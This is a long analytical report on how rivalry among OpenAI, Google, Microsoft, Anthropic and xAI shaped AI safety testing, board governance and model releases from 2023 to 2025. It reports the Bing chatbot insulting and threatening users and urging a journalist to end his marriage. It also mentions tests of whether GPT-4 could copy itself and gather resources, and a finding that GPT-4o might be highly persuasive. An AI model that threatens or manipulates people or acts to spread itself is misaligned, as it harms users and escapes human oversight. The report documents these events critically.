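Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Fortune (2023) presented the announcement as a response to ChatGPT and to Microsoft's new $10 billion investment in OpenAI. In Google's promotional material, Bard made a factual error about a space telescope. Alphabet then lost about $100 billion in market value in a day, which suggests that competition did not always reward haste.

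Google asked its employees to test Bard before opening it to the public in March 2023. One called it "a pathological liar" and another "cringe-worthy". An employee who asked Bard how to land a plane said it regularly gave advice that would have caused a crash. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Bloomberg, 2023) took these remarks from screenshots of internal discussions, and also drew on interviews with 18 current and former workers. It reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance group, had overruled a finding by members of the group that Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that senior leaders had made the decision and had approved only a limited experiment with extra safeguards.

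Staff trying to break any chatbot of the time, including ChatGPT, would have found alarming answers. Google's change in conduct is stronger evidence than such answers, and it is the clearest example from these two years of competition affecting a decision. The company had held back a similar product for more than a year, then altered its review process within weeks of a rival's success.

### Microsoft and the warnings from India

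Microsoft had little to lose in search, where Bing was a distant second to Google. On 7 February 2023, a day after the Bard announcement, Microsoft introduced a Bing chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that week, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

The chatbot soon began to insult and threaten some users. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* recounts the most famous conversation, in which the chatbot urged Roose, a journalist, to end his marriage and stay with it for good. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and ten days after the launch it limited users to five questions per session.

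In November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum about a rude and erratic Bing chatbot called Sidney. Microsoft therefore had access to a warning, though one complaint does not prove that the managers who approved the launch knew about the problem. Microsoft had been testing an early version of the chatbot in India. It later confirmed that some of these tests had used a precursor of GPT-4, and that the safety board it shared with OpenAI had not reviewed them beforehand. According to Heath, Tasha McCauley, another OpenAI director at the time, agreed in a deposition that Altman had failed to disclose the unreviewed test.

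### GPT-4 gets more time

OpenAI treated GPT-4 differently from ChatGPT. Brockman says that the model finished training in about August 2022 and that OpenAI then waited six months to launch it. According to the system card, OpenAI spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements. Either was a long wait by the standards of 2024 and 2025, when developers cut testing times.

OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts, many of them for red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help, and found it ineffective at this. But the centre worked with early versions and could not give the model extra training for the task, so its result is weaker evidence of what a determined user could do with the finished model.

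Before launching GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI also considered how the release might affect its rivals. In the system card, it named the risk of "racing dynamics leading to a decline in safety standards". It had asked expert forecasters how different ways of releasing the model might speed up the field, and they predicted that a further six-month delay or a quieter launch would reduce the acceleration. OpenAI did not delay the release by another six months or a similar period, and it noted that keeping quiet had not helped much with recent releases.

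The long testing period did not satisfy Nathan Labenz, one of the red teamers, although he supported the launch because he expected the good to outweigh the bad. In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he recalls telling OpenAI that it did not have the model "anywhere close to under control" and that the next generation might be too dangerous to release. He asked whether the company had set any conditions the model had to meet before release, and OpenAI would not tell him.

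On 14 March Microsoft revealed that its Bing chatbot had been running on GPT-4 all along. Some of the public had therefore been using the model for five weeks before its official launch, in a version that behaved much worse than the one OpenAI released after months of careful work.

### The call for a pause

On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It described an "out-of-control race" among AI laboratories and called on all of them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all the key developers, and governments were to impose it if the developers could not arrange it quickly. The first signatories included Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and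 Stuart Russell, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed.

No major developer agreed to pause. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Pichai thought a pause could not work without governments. Others argued that a pause would only help China.

The proposal would also have affected the companies unequally. Only OpenAI had a model at the level of GPT-4, so its competitors could have kept training until they caught up, while OpenAI could not have trained a stronger one. Yet OpenAI could have accepted part of the request without changing its plans much, since Altman said in the same April remarks that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. But he did not promise this, and outsiders could not check it, so Google and Anthropic had little reason to slow down in return.

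Anthropic had raced less than OpenAI in 2022, but by April 2023 it was raising money to compete. That month TechCrunch reported on an investor pitch in which Anthropic planned to build a model ten times more capable than the best then available. Anthropic expected the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 to be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". A company that believes this will see any pause as dangerous unless it is sure that its rivals have paused too.

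Musk signed the letter while he was setting up a competitor. SiliconANGLE's *Google employees say Bard AI was pushed out despite ethical flaws* (2023) noted that he was raising funds for an AI start-up in April. At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked him why he had not disclosed his plans, and he said it was "just an open, non-binding letter", according to TechYes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. The same article states that he signed shortly before he incorporated xAI, but Nevada's company records show that xAI was incorporated on 9 March, almost two weeks before the letter appeared.

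A pause that held back the leader would have helped a newcomer like Musk, but this does not show that he was insincere, since he had warned about AI for years. In February 2023 Altman emailed him that his public attacks on OpenAI hurt, and that OpenAI had made sure neither Google nor anyone else was on a path to "unilateral control over AGI". Musk apologised for hurting him but wrote that "the fate of civilization is at stake". In July he presented xAI as an alternative to Google and to OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. He and Altman had founded OpenAI in 2015 because they distrusted the leading developer, and he founded xAI because he had come to distrust OpenAI.

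### Promises without a pause

On 21 July 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, to share information about risks, and to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They also promised to publish reports on their models' abilities and limits, and to develop watermarks or other ways to mark AI-generated material. Eight more companies joined in September. xAI, which Musk had announced on 12 July, was in neither group.

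Because the companies made the promises together, none had to take on outside testing alone, which removed one obstacle to caution. But they faced no penalty for breaking the promises. Most of the promises also applied only to future models more powerful than the best already released, so a company that had fallen behind could release a model roughly as strong as GPT-4 without having to follow them.

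Five days after the White House event, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research, common standards and the exchange of information about risks. In October it hired its first director and, with philanthropic donors, announced a research fund of more than $10 million. The forum gave rivals a regular way to talk about safety, which they would need to coordinate any slowdown. It had no power to inspect its members or delay their releases.

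In December 2023 an article in The Barrington Hills Observer (2023) found it unclear how much the companies' voluntary guidelines would matter. That week Google demonstrated Gemini Ultra, its competitor to GPT-4. The eight July commitments covered a model of that kind but set no minimum testing time, so a company could keep them all and still test its next model for just a week.

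## November 2023 to 2024: the firing of Sam Altman and the loss of safety staff

Nobody could enforce the promises the companies made at the White House, but OpenAI had an internal check. It was controlled by a nonprofit board that could dismiss the chief executive without investors' approval. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors voted to remove Altman. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the directors who had voted to remove him had agreed to leave the board.

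### How four votes became enough

Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, a former congressman, all left the board in 2023. Rivalry may have contributed to two of these departures, since Hoffman had co-founded Inflection and Zilis was close to Musk, who was setting up xAI. That left Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three directors who did not work for OpenAI: Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. The six could not agree on new members. Willison (2023), summarising a New York Times article published during the crisis, noted that the directors seemed to have been fighting for over a year.

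Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least that long. In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit in October 2025, he said he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". When the independent directors asked him for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of turning executives against one another. He did not show Altman the memo because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear, according to Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*. He also wrote a memo criticising Brockman.

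Part of the memo concerned the quarrel that led to Anthropic's founding. It faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Amodei's demands to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever testified that he thought the demands were unfair and that Altman should have refused them outright. The Times article, citing three people, said that before leaving OpenAI, Amodei and other researchers had gone to the board to try to push Altman out. Commercial rivalry is a poor explanation for these complaints, because Amodei and Sutskever made them while they still worked at OpenAI, before either ran a competitor.

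Some of the memo's evidence was weak. Most of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever did not check her stories with the other people involved. One section alleged that Altman had lied to Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed review by the Deployment Safety Board, a panel OpenAI shared with Microsoft. When asked in 2025, Sutskever did not know whether the model had gone through this review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

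At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits, to assume that Altman had released the model without a review and misled colleagues about it. Schizer said no board could accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour. His answer relied on the lawyer's assumptions, so it does not help establish what Altman did.

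An Atlantic article excerpted in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* reported that, shortly before the firing, Altman was "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency". If the allegation is true, it is the part of the crisis that most directly concerns a decision about safety. The reason for the hurry may have been pressure from a competitor, or the date of OpenAI's first developer conference, where the company announced GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November.

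### A director praises Anthropic

Altman, meanwhile, was trying to get Toner off the board. In October 2023 she and two co-authors had published a paper on how governments and AI companies can make their intentions believable, through CSET, the Georgetown University think tank where she worked. It recommended costly signals, which are statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it backs down. A company can make a public promise that it would be embarrassing to break, spend money on testing facilities before anyone asks, or accept checks that will cost it money for years. It can also make an investment whose cost it can partly recover later, such as research into models that are easier to interpret.

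The paper discussed OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 and Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back. Giving up a head start is a much greater sacrifice than publishing a report, so by the paper's logic Anthropic had sent the more convincing signal. An outside academic could have written this without causing much trouble, but Toner sat on OpenAI's board.

Altman complained to colleagues that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," in an email that the Times saw and Futurism quoted. He thought the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over a data leak. His stated worry was about the regulator rather than losing customers to Anthropic, although the paper's praise for a competitor probably added to his displeasure.

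Toner says that Altman then lied to other directors to get her removed (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Sutskever confirmed in testimony that he had discussed her removal with Altman and had supported it at one point. He remembered the paper as praising Anthropic, and thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish it. Most directors of ordinary companies would probably agree, but OpenAI's directors had a duty to a mission of making AGI benefit humanity, and a competitor's safer practice was relevant to that.

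The move against Altman began before the dispute over the paper. By Toner's account, the board was "already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him" when the dispute broke out. But the paper gave his opponents a reason to hurry. They had a majority of four to two, but losing Toner would have reduced it to three to two, and Sutskever alone could then have saved Altman by changing his mind.

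### Five days in November

The four directors dismissed Altman by video call at about noon on Friday 17 November, after a few minutes' warning. They also removed Brockman from the board. They said in a statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them, but gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman resigned from the company that evening, and three senior researchers followed him. McCauley later testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them "There's been an evil coup."

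On Saturday investors pressed for Altman's return, and the board began to discuss it. That day or the next, directors also talked to Anthropic about a merger. At a meeting with the board, OpenAI's executives warned that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and said this would be inconsistent with its mission. As Sutskever remembered it, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but his answer at that point was "definitely" no. Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that Toner later said a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her.

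Altman and Brockman went to the office on Sunday to negotiate, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft mediated. Murati meant to rehire them both. Fortune (2026) reported from the trial that when Altman texted her to ask whether things were going in a good or bad direction, she answered, "Sam this is very bad". The board then replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written that weekend, judged that the directors had "effectively ended OpenAI as we know it".

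Microsoft announced on Monday that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at the company. The same day, 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and publicly apologised for his part in the firing.

Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal, and Altman returned. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman. The economist Lawrence Summers joined him on the new board, and D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation into his conduct.

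Sutskever thinks the directors rushed the process because they were inexperienced. Toner told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that they had considered nearly everything critics accused them of overlooking, and that she still stood behind the big decisions. She said she could not give a full account, partly because of confidentiality, so outsiders cannot really test her defence.

### What Microsoft's offer changed

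The employees said in their letter that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone, which made their threat to leave believable. Individual researchers could have gone to Google or Anthropic, but only a company with enormous amounts of money and computing power could take almost the whole staff at once.

Microsoft's offer to hire all of OpenAI's staff also limited what the directors could achieve by refusing to reinstate Altman. A director who thought OpenAI was becoming dangerous might have accepted its collapse if the work then stopped. But Altman and the staff would have continued the same work inside a much larger company, with no nonprofit above them. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and investor, was about to become a direct competitor staffed by OpenAI's own people.

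Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its value early in the year, and the firing put that sale in doubt. The letter is therefore poor evidence of what the staff thought of Altman's honesty, since people could have signed out of loyalty, to protect their savings or because everyone around them had signed. Toner has said that many also feared retaliation if they did not support him.

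Murati supplied much of the material for Sutskever's memo, and she testified in 2026 that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". But Khaleej Times reported that she wanted him to stay because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

Altman later said in a podcast interview that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure, according to California Insider. When the interview came up at the trial, OpenAI's lawyer had him clarify that the old board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. That is formally correct, but the directors rehired him and appointed their successors because the company was about to lose nearly all its staff.

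### The call to Anthropic

According to reports at the time, the board approached Dario Amodei about a merger and he turned it down. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever testified that he did not know who had contacted whom, but that Anthropic had proposed to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. As Drew reported for The Information, this could have put Amodei in charge of the company he had left three years earlier. Sutskever recalled a call on which Dario and Daniela Amodei were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, which he could not name. The talks ended almost immediately.

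Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal. He said the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner publicly denied arranging the call and said he was wrong that the other directors were in favour. Both accounts come from people who took part, and only Sutskever's was under oath. But he did not clearly remember how the contact began or which day the call took place, so his testimony is weak support for the claim that Anthropic approached OpenAI first.

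OpenAI's lawyer used Sutskever's deposition to suggest that Toner had ties to Anthropic. She asked him about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and about Holden Karnofsky, who was also associated with it and is married to Daniela Amodei. This connection might explain why Toner would trust Anthropic's leaders, but it is not evidence that she fired Altman for their benefit. The directors also had a simpler reason to call Dario Amodei, since they urgently needed a chief executive and he was one of the few people who had led research on frontier models.

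A merger would have removed one of the main competitors from the race. OpenAI had promised something similar in its Charter if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI. The merger would also have combined two of the strongest research groups, and might have made Google hurry. Its effect on safety would have depended on how well Amodei could govern the combined company, where most of the staff wanted Altman back.

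### What the directors distrusted

During the crisis, people guessed that the board had acted because of a frightening technical breakthrough. Toner has denied this. Shear, who had no part in the firing, said that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

The reasons the directors have since given for firing Altman mostly concern his honesty. In May 2024 Toner said that he had withheld information for years and sometimes lied outright. Her examples included his undisclosed ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund and inaccurate information he gave about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said that two executives had described "psychological abuse" by him. McCauley testified to "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behaviour and to a toxic culture in which other people copied his dishonesty. She also feared that the board was losing meaningful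 oversight as the safety stakes were rising.

The New Yorker's investigation of April 2026 drew on memos by both Sutskever and Amodei. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Sutskever and Amodei clashed with Altman years apart but recorded similar complaints, which makes it less likely that either invented them. But both had also been in a struggle for authority with him and might have mistaken ordinary management failings for deceit.

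Altman disputes the charge. He told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that "I was not trying to deceive the board", ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported. Musk's lawyer pointed out that seven former OpenAI officials had called Altman untrustworthy. When the lawyer asked whether he had misled people in business, Altman first said he believed he was honest. When pressed, he answered "I do not think so", according to DW.

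In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the law firm WilmerHale had finished investigating the firing. The firm found that a breakdown of trust led to the decision, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". According to OpenAI's summary, the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The New Yorker found that nobody had released a written report, so outsiders have to rely on that summary. The summary is compatible with much of what Toner says. She could have concluded that the board would not hear about a dangerous product while Altman was in charge, even if she had no particular product in mind.

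Most of these complaints could have arisen at a company without rivals, where an executive can still mislead directors about a fund he owns or tell two colleagues opposite things. Competition explains part of the quarrel over Toner's paper, and perhaps some of the impatience with safety reviews. It influenced the outcome much more, because another company was ready to hire the staff and OpenAI's lead over its rivals had made employees' shares so valuable.

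Toner and McCauley concluded more broadly in The Economist in May 2024 that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives." OpenAI would have faced that pressure even as a monopoly, but its staff would have had no other developer to join.

### The team that was promised a fifth

OpenAI had created its Superalignment team in July 2023, under Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. That amount was fixed, so it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company grew. If capacity doubled every year, the share would fall to a twentieth after two years.

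Fortune (2024) reported that the team never got the promised share of computing power. Its unnamed sources said OpenAI routinely rejected the team's requests for extra capacity. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Murati was among those who made the decisions. Neither responded to Fortune. In December 2023, the team published experiments on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but a source said the shortage of computing power had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

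Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. On 17 May Leike wrote, in a post that Hetzner quoted, that safety at OpenAI had for years "taken a backseat to shiny products". Eleven days later he joined Anthropic. His new job gave him a stake in how the two companies compared, but he was in a position to know what resources his team had received, and Fortune's sources supported what he said about computing power. His broader judgement of OpenAI's safety culture is harder to check.

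Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. In a longer response, he and Brockman defended the company's record and said that delaying releases to meet safety requirements would be acceptable. They did not explain what had happened to the promised computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team and spread its work across the company.

Competition probably made the shortage worse, since OpenAI needed the same chips to train its next models and to run products that competed with Google's. But a company with no rivals and a hundred million users would also have been short of chips. OpenAI made its promise seven months after ChatGPT came out, when it already knew it was in a race. Its managers could have foreseen the conflict, and when it came they repeatedly decided against the safety team.

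Another group, the AGI Readiness Team, lasted until late 2024. Rosie Campbell, who worked there, testified that OpenAI had shifted its focus from research towards products, and that the directors who joined after the crisis lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. OpenAI let the team's members look for other jobs in the company, but she left because she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted. Asked at the trial about OpenAI's need for computing power, she agreed that commercial products required it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". OpenAI's leaders, by contrast, had believed since 2017 that a laboratory without vast computing power would not matter.

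### Paying for silence

Few of those who left before Leike had criticised OpenAI in public. One reason, Vox reported in May 2024, was that departing employees had to sign an agreement not to disparage the company. If they refused or broke it, they could lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Jacob Hilton, a former researcher, said he had signed only to keep his equity, and that the agreement also barred him from disclosing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on safety, gave up his shares so that he could speak freely.

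Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologised for the clause, called it "one of the few times I've been genuinely embarrassed running OpenAI", and said he had not known about it. Critics accused him of lying because Vox had found his signature on company documents that allowed OpenAI to take equity back, though he may have signed them without reading every clause. OpenAI then released former employees from the agreements.

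The clause restrained criticism of OpenAI, including criticism that used no confidential information. Nothing suggests that the company wrote it to keep secrets from rivals, since ordinary confidentiality agreements already covered those. But competition had made the shares extremely valuable, which made the threat of losing them much more effective. Because of the clause, former staff's silence about the company's conduct before May 2024 is weak evidence that they were satisfied with it. That was less true by the time of the dismissals and resignations of 2026, when several people who had left spoke openly.

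### New companies from the wreckage

In June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence with investor Daniel Gross and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Levy. The company planned to release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Its founders said this would shield their work from short-term commercial pressure. In September they raised $1 billion.

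The company had no product to launch sooner when a competitor released something. It still had to compete for chips and researchers, and its investors would presumably want a return eventually. Outsiders also have little chance to check how safe a laboratory's methods are when it works in private. When asked under oath why he had left OpenAI, Sutskever did not mention safety and said that he "had a big new vision" that seemed more suitable for a new company.

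Murati resigned in September 2024 and announced Thinking Machines Lab the following February. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who had worked on the interface that became ChatGPT, joined her after about six months at Anthropic. The company raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion, before it had released a product. Murati's departure is less closely connected to the board crisis than Sutskever's. She stayed for ten months after the crisis, and investors were offering so much money that a former technology chief of OpenAI could have left to start a company without any quarrel.

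Leike's move probably affected competition more in the short run. He could resume his research at Anthropic, which already had a frontier model and customers, while the two start-ups had to build everything from the beginning. None of the three moves led to a new chatbot that competed with OpenAI's in 2024, but they gave OpenAI's researchers more places to go and the company more reason to pay them to stay.

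## 2024 and 2025: shorter testing, late safety reports and the fight for researchers

OpenAI gave its next major model, GPT-4o, about a week of testing for catastrophic risks and launched it on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Over the following year, critics accused OpenAI, Google and xAI of rushing their tests or withholding safety reports. They usually blamed competition, though only some cases offer much evidence of it.

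### GPT-4o and Google's conference

According to unnamed insiders interviewed for *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024), Google's conference had "largely dictated" the launch date. OpenAI wanted to draw attention away from Google's announcements and avoid the impression that Google was pulling ahead. One source said the safety teams had nine days and worked more than 20 hours a day. The teams begged Murati for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, over the objections of the commercial teams, but this time she told them the date could not move.

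The Washington Post reported, in an investigation reprinted by the Sun Journal, that OpenAI tested GPT-4o's safety in a single week and had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. GPT-4o was the first big trial of the Preparedness Framework, which the company had published five months earlier to guide its safety work. A member of the preparedness team confirmed the one-week period and said the timing had been "squeezed", but thought it had been long enough to complete the tests. The team had rehearsed and lined up human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with Murati and other leaders in April that, if the test results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already checked.

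The fallback was sensible, but it could work only if a problem showed up within the week. One of Fortune's sources said the team had not fully finished or verified its tests by the launch. The source also said a researcher later found that GPT-4o might pose a "high" risk of persuading people to change their beliefs or actions, a level at which OpenAI had promised not to release a model. OpenAI replied that the later tests were flawed and that its original rating of "medium" was right. Without the researcher's data, outsiders cannot tell who was correct.

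Testing also extended beyond that one compressed week. OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red teamers between early March and late June, according to the system card it published that August, so some saw early versions two months before the launch and others were still testing six weeks after it. OpenAI held back some of the model's audio and video features for further safety work.

The length of the main tests is well established, because a member of the team that ran them confirmed it. The evidence linking the release date to Google comes from anonymous sources, and OpenAI says that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. Still, the model came out one day before Google's biggest event of the year, which seems unlikely to be a coincidence.

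The rush has since become part of several lawsuits. In August 2025 the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported on a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide. They alleged that Altman moved up the launch to compete with Google and made proper testing impossible. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) goes further, alleging that he personally overruled his safety team. Both allegations are untested, and the 2026 complaint repeats a remark about the launch party from the Post's investigation, so it is not fully independent evidence. The shortened tests were designed to find catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so another month of them might have revealed little about how the chatbot treated a distressed teenager.

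In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. Fortune's source said Altman insisted on a quick release largely to show potential investors that OpenAI was still ahead of its competitors. Some employees thought the model too inconsistent and not safe enough. The team that normally makes a model safer and more helpful before launch was still working on o1 weeks after the release. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, defended the release and said the company had evaluated o1 rigorously. Competition seems to have influenced this release through OpenAI's fundraising rather than through a particular rival launch.

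### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for checks that used to take months. The newspaper had eight sources, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). Other outlets soon repeated the story, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). A tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* said this was the time to be more cautious, not less.

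The summaries differ on which rivals were responsible. City AM named Google, Meta and xAI, while TechBriefly named DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable R1 model had alarmed American investors in January. The disagreement suggests general pressure to release quickly more than a reaction to any one product.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's o3 before its release on 16 April. METR wrote that it had tested the model in "a relatively short time" and would expect the model to score higher with more effort, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR did not say why OpenAI had given it so little time.

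OpenAI responded that automated tools had made testing faster and that it tested versions close to the final model. When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly revised safety framework. The defence is partly reasonable, because software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, and a model that differs only slightly from its predecessor needs fewer new tests. GPT-4, which was tested for six months, was a much larger step than most of the models that followed. But automation does little to shorten a trial in which volunteers attempt a task with and without a model's help, and testers may not think of a new way to misuse a model in the first few days. Testing a near-final version can also miss changes made in the last round of training.

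The testing of o3 also began much earlier than these reports might suggest. When OpenAI announced the model in December 2024, Willison noted that the company was opening it to public safety testing that day, almost four months before its release. Outsiders may well have had months with an early version but only days with the released one.

### Late reports and missing ones

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. OpenAI launched a popular image generator in ChatGPT the same day, and Transformer, a newsletter about AI policy, thought this had drawn all the attention away from Google. The newsletter also called Google's launch "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory". At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers had promised to disclose their models' abilities and be open about their risk assessments. The White House commitments of 2023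 also required such reports. It would have been hard for Google to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro was too weak to be covered, because it was advertising the model as ahead of its competitors by "meaningful margins".

On 2 April 2025, a Google spokesperson said that the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a report was coming (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called its safety information "meager". Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". It published a longer report in late June, but 60 British lawmakers still accused it of a breach of trust that August (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of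 trust’*).

Google defended the delay by saying the model was still a preview. It said it would publish a detailed report once the whole model family was generally available, but the public had been able to use the preview since March. The lawmakers asked Google to count a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, which would end the delay between public access and the report.

Other companies also released models or tools with late, thin or missing safety reports. OpenAI published the system card for Deep Research, a tool that compiles long reports from the web, weeks after releasing it. It published none for GPT-4.1, arguing that this was "not a frontier model". Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's.

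Bankston and Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, both blamed competition for the missing Gemini card, but neither claimed inside knowledge. If Google had finished its tests, writing up the results would have delayed the launch by days or weeks at most. The company may have put other work first, or wanted to keep details from competitors. It was more punctual with Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates that model's card to 18 November 2025, the day the model came out. Competition with OpenAI was at least as intense by then, so it cannot fully explain the delay in March. New European rules on documenting AI models, which took effect in August, and criticism of Gemini 2.5 Pro may have made Google more punctual.

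xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no system card. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) described the company as being in an "accelerating race" with OpenAI, Anthropic and others. But xAI had not published safety tests for earlier Grok models either, so the omission looks more like a habit than a response to a rival. Anthropic faced the same competitors, and it had published a card of more than 100 pages with Claude Opus 4 in May.

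xAI did not answer questions about the missing card from Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said that it had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". Boaz Barak of OpenAI also criticised it, while acknowledging that he worked for a competitor, in a post quoted in Storyboard18's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn*. Their employers' interests matter little here, because anyone could see that there was no card. xAI published one about six weeks after the launch. By April 2026, in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), it was reporting on malicious use, loss of control and several dangerous capabilities.

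| Model and launch | Shortfall | Rival in view | Company's reply | Evidence that competition was the cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Main risk tests took seven to nine days | Google's conference the next day | Cut no corners; rivals do not set its dates | Strong: insiders' accounts and the date |
| o1 preview, September 2024 | Staff thought it was not ready | No single product | Rigorous evaluation | Moderate: one unnamed source |
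| OpenAI's models, early 2025 | Days of testing instead of months | Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek | Automation makes tests faster | Moderate: eight sources, no specific launch |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Card three weeks late | ChatGPT's image generator | Tested before release; kept its promises | Weak: outside experts' opinions |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | No card for six weeks | OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | None to Fortune; an adviser said xAI had run tests | Weak: earlier models had no card either |

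### Decisions that went the other way

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its long-promised downloadable model. Altman said the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. OpenAI released the model on 5 August. Chinese companies were releasing strong open models that summer, so waiting had a commercial cost, though not a very large one because the delay lasted only a few weeks. The delay may also have given OpenAI time to improve the model in other ways.

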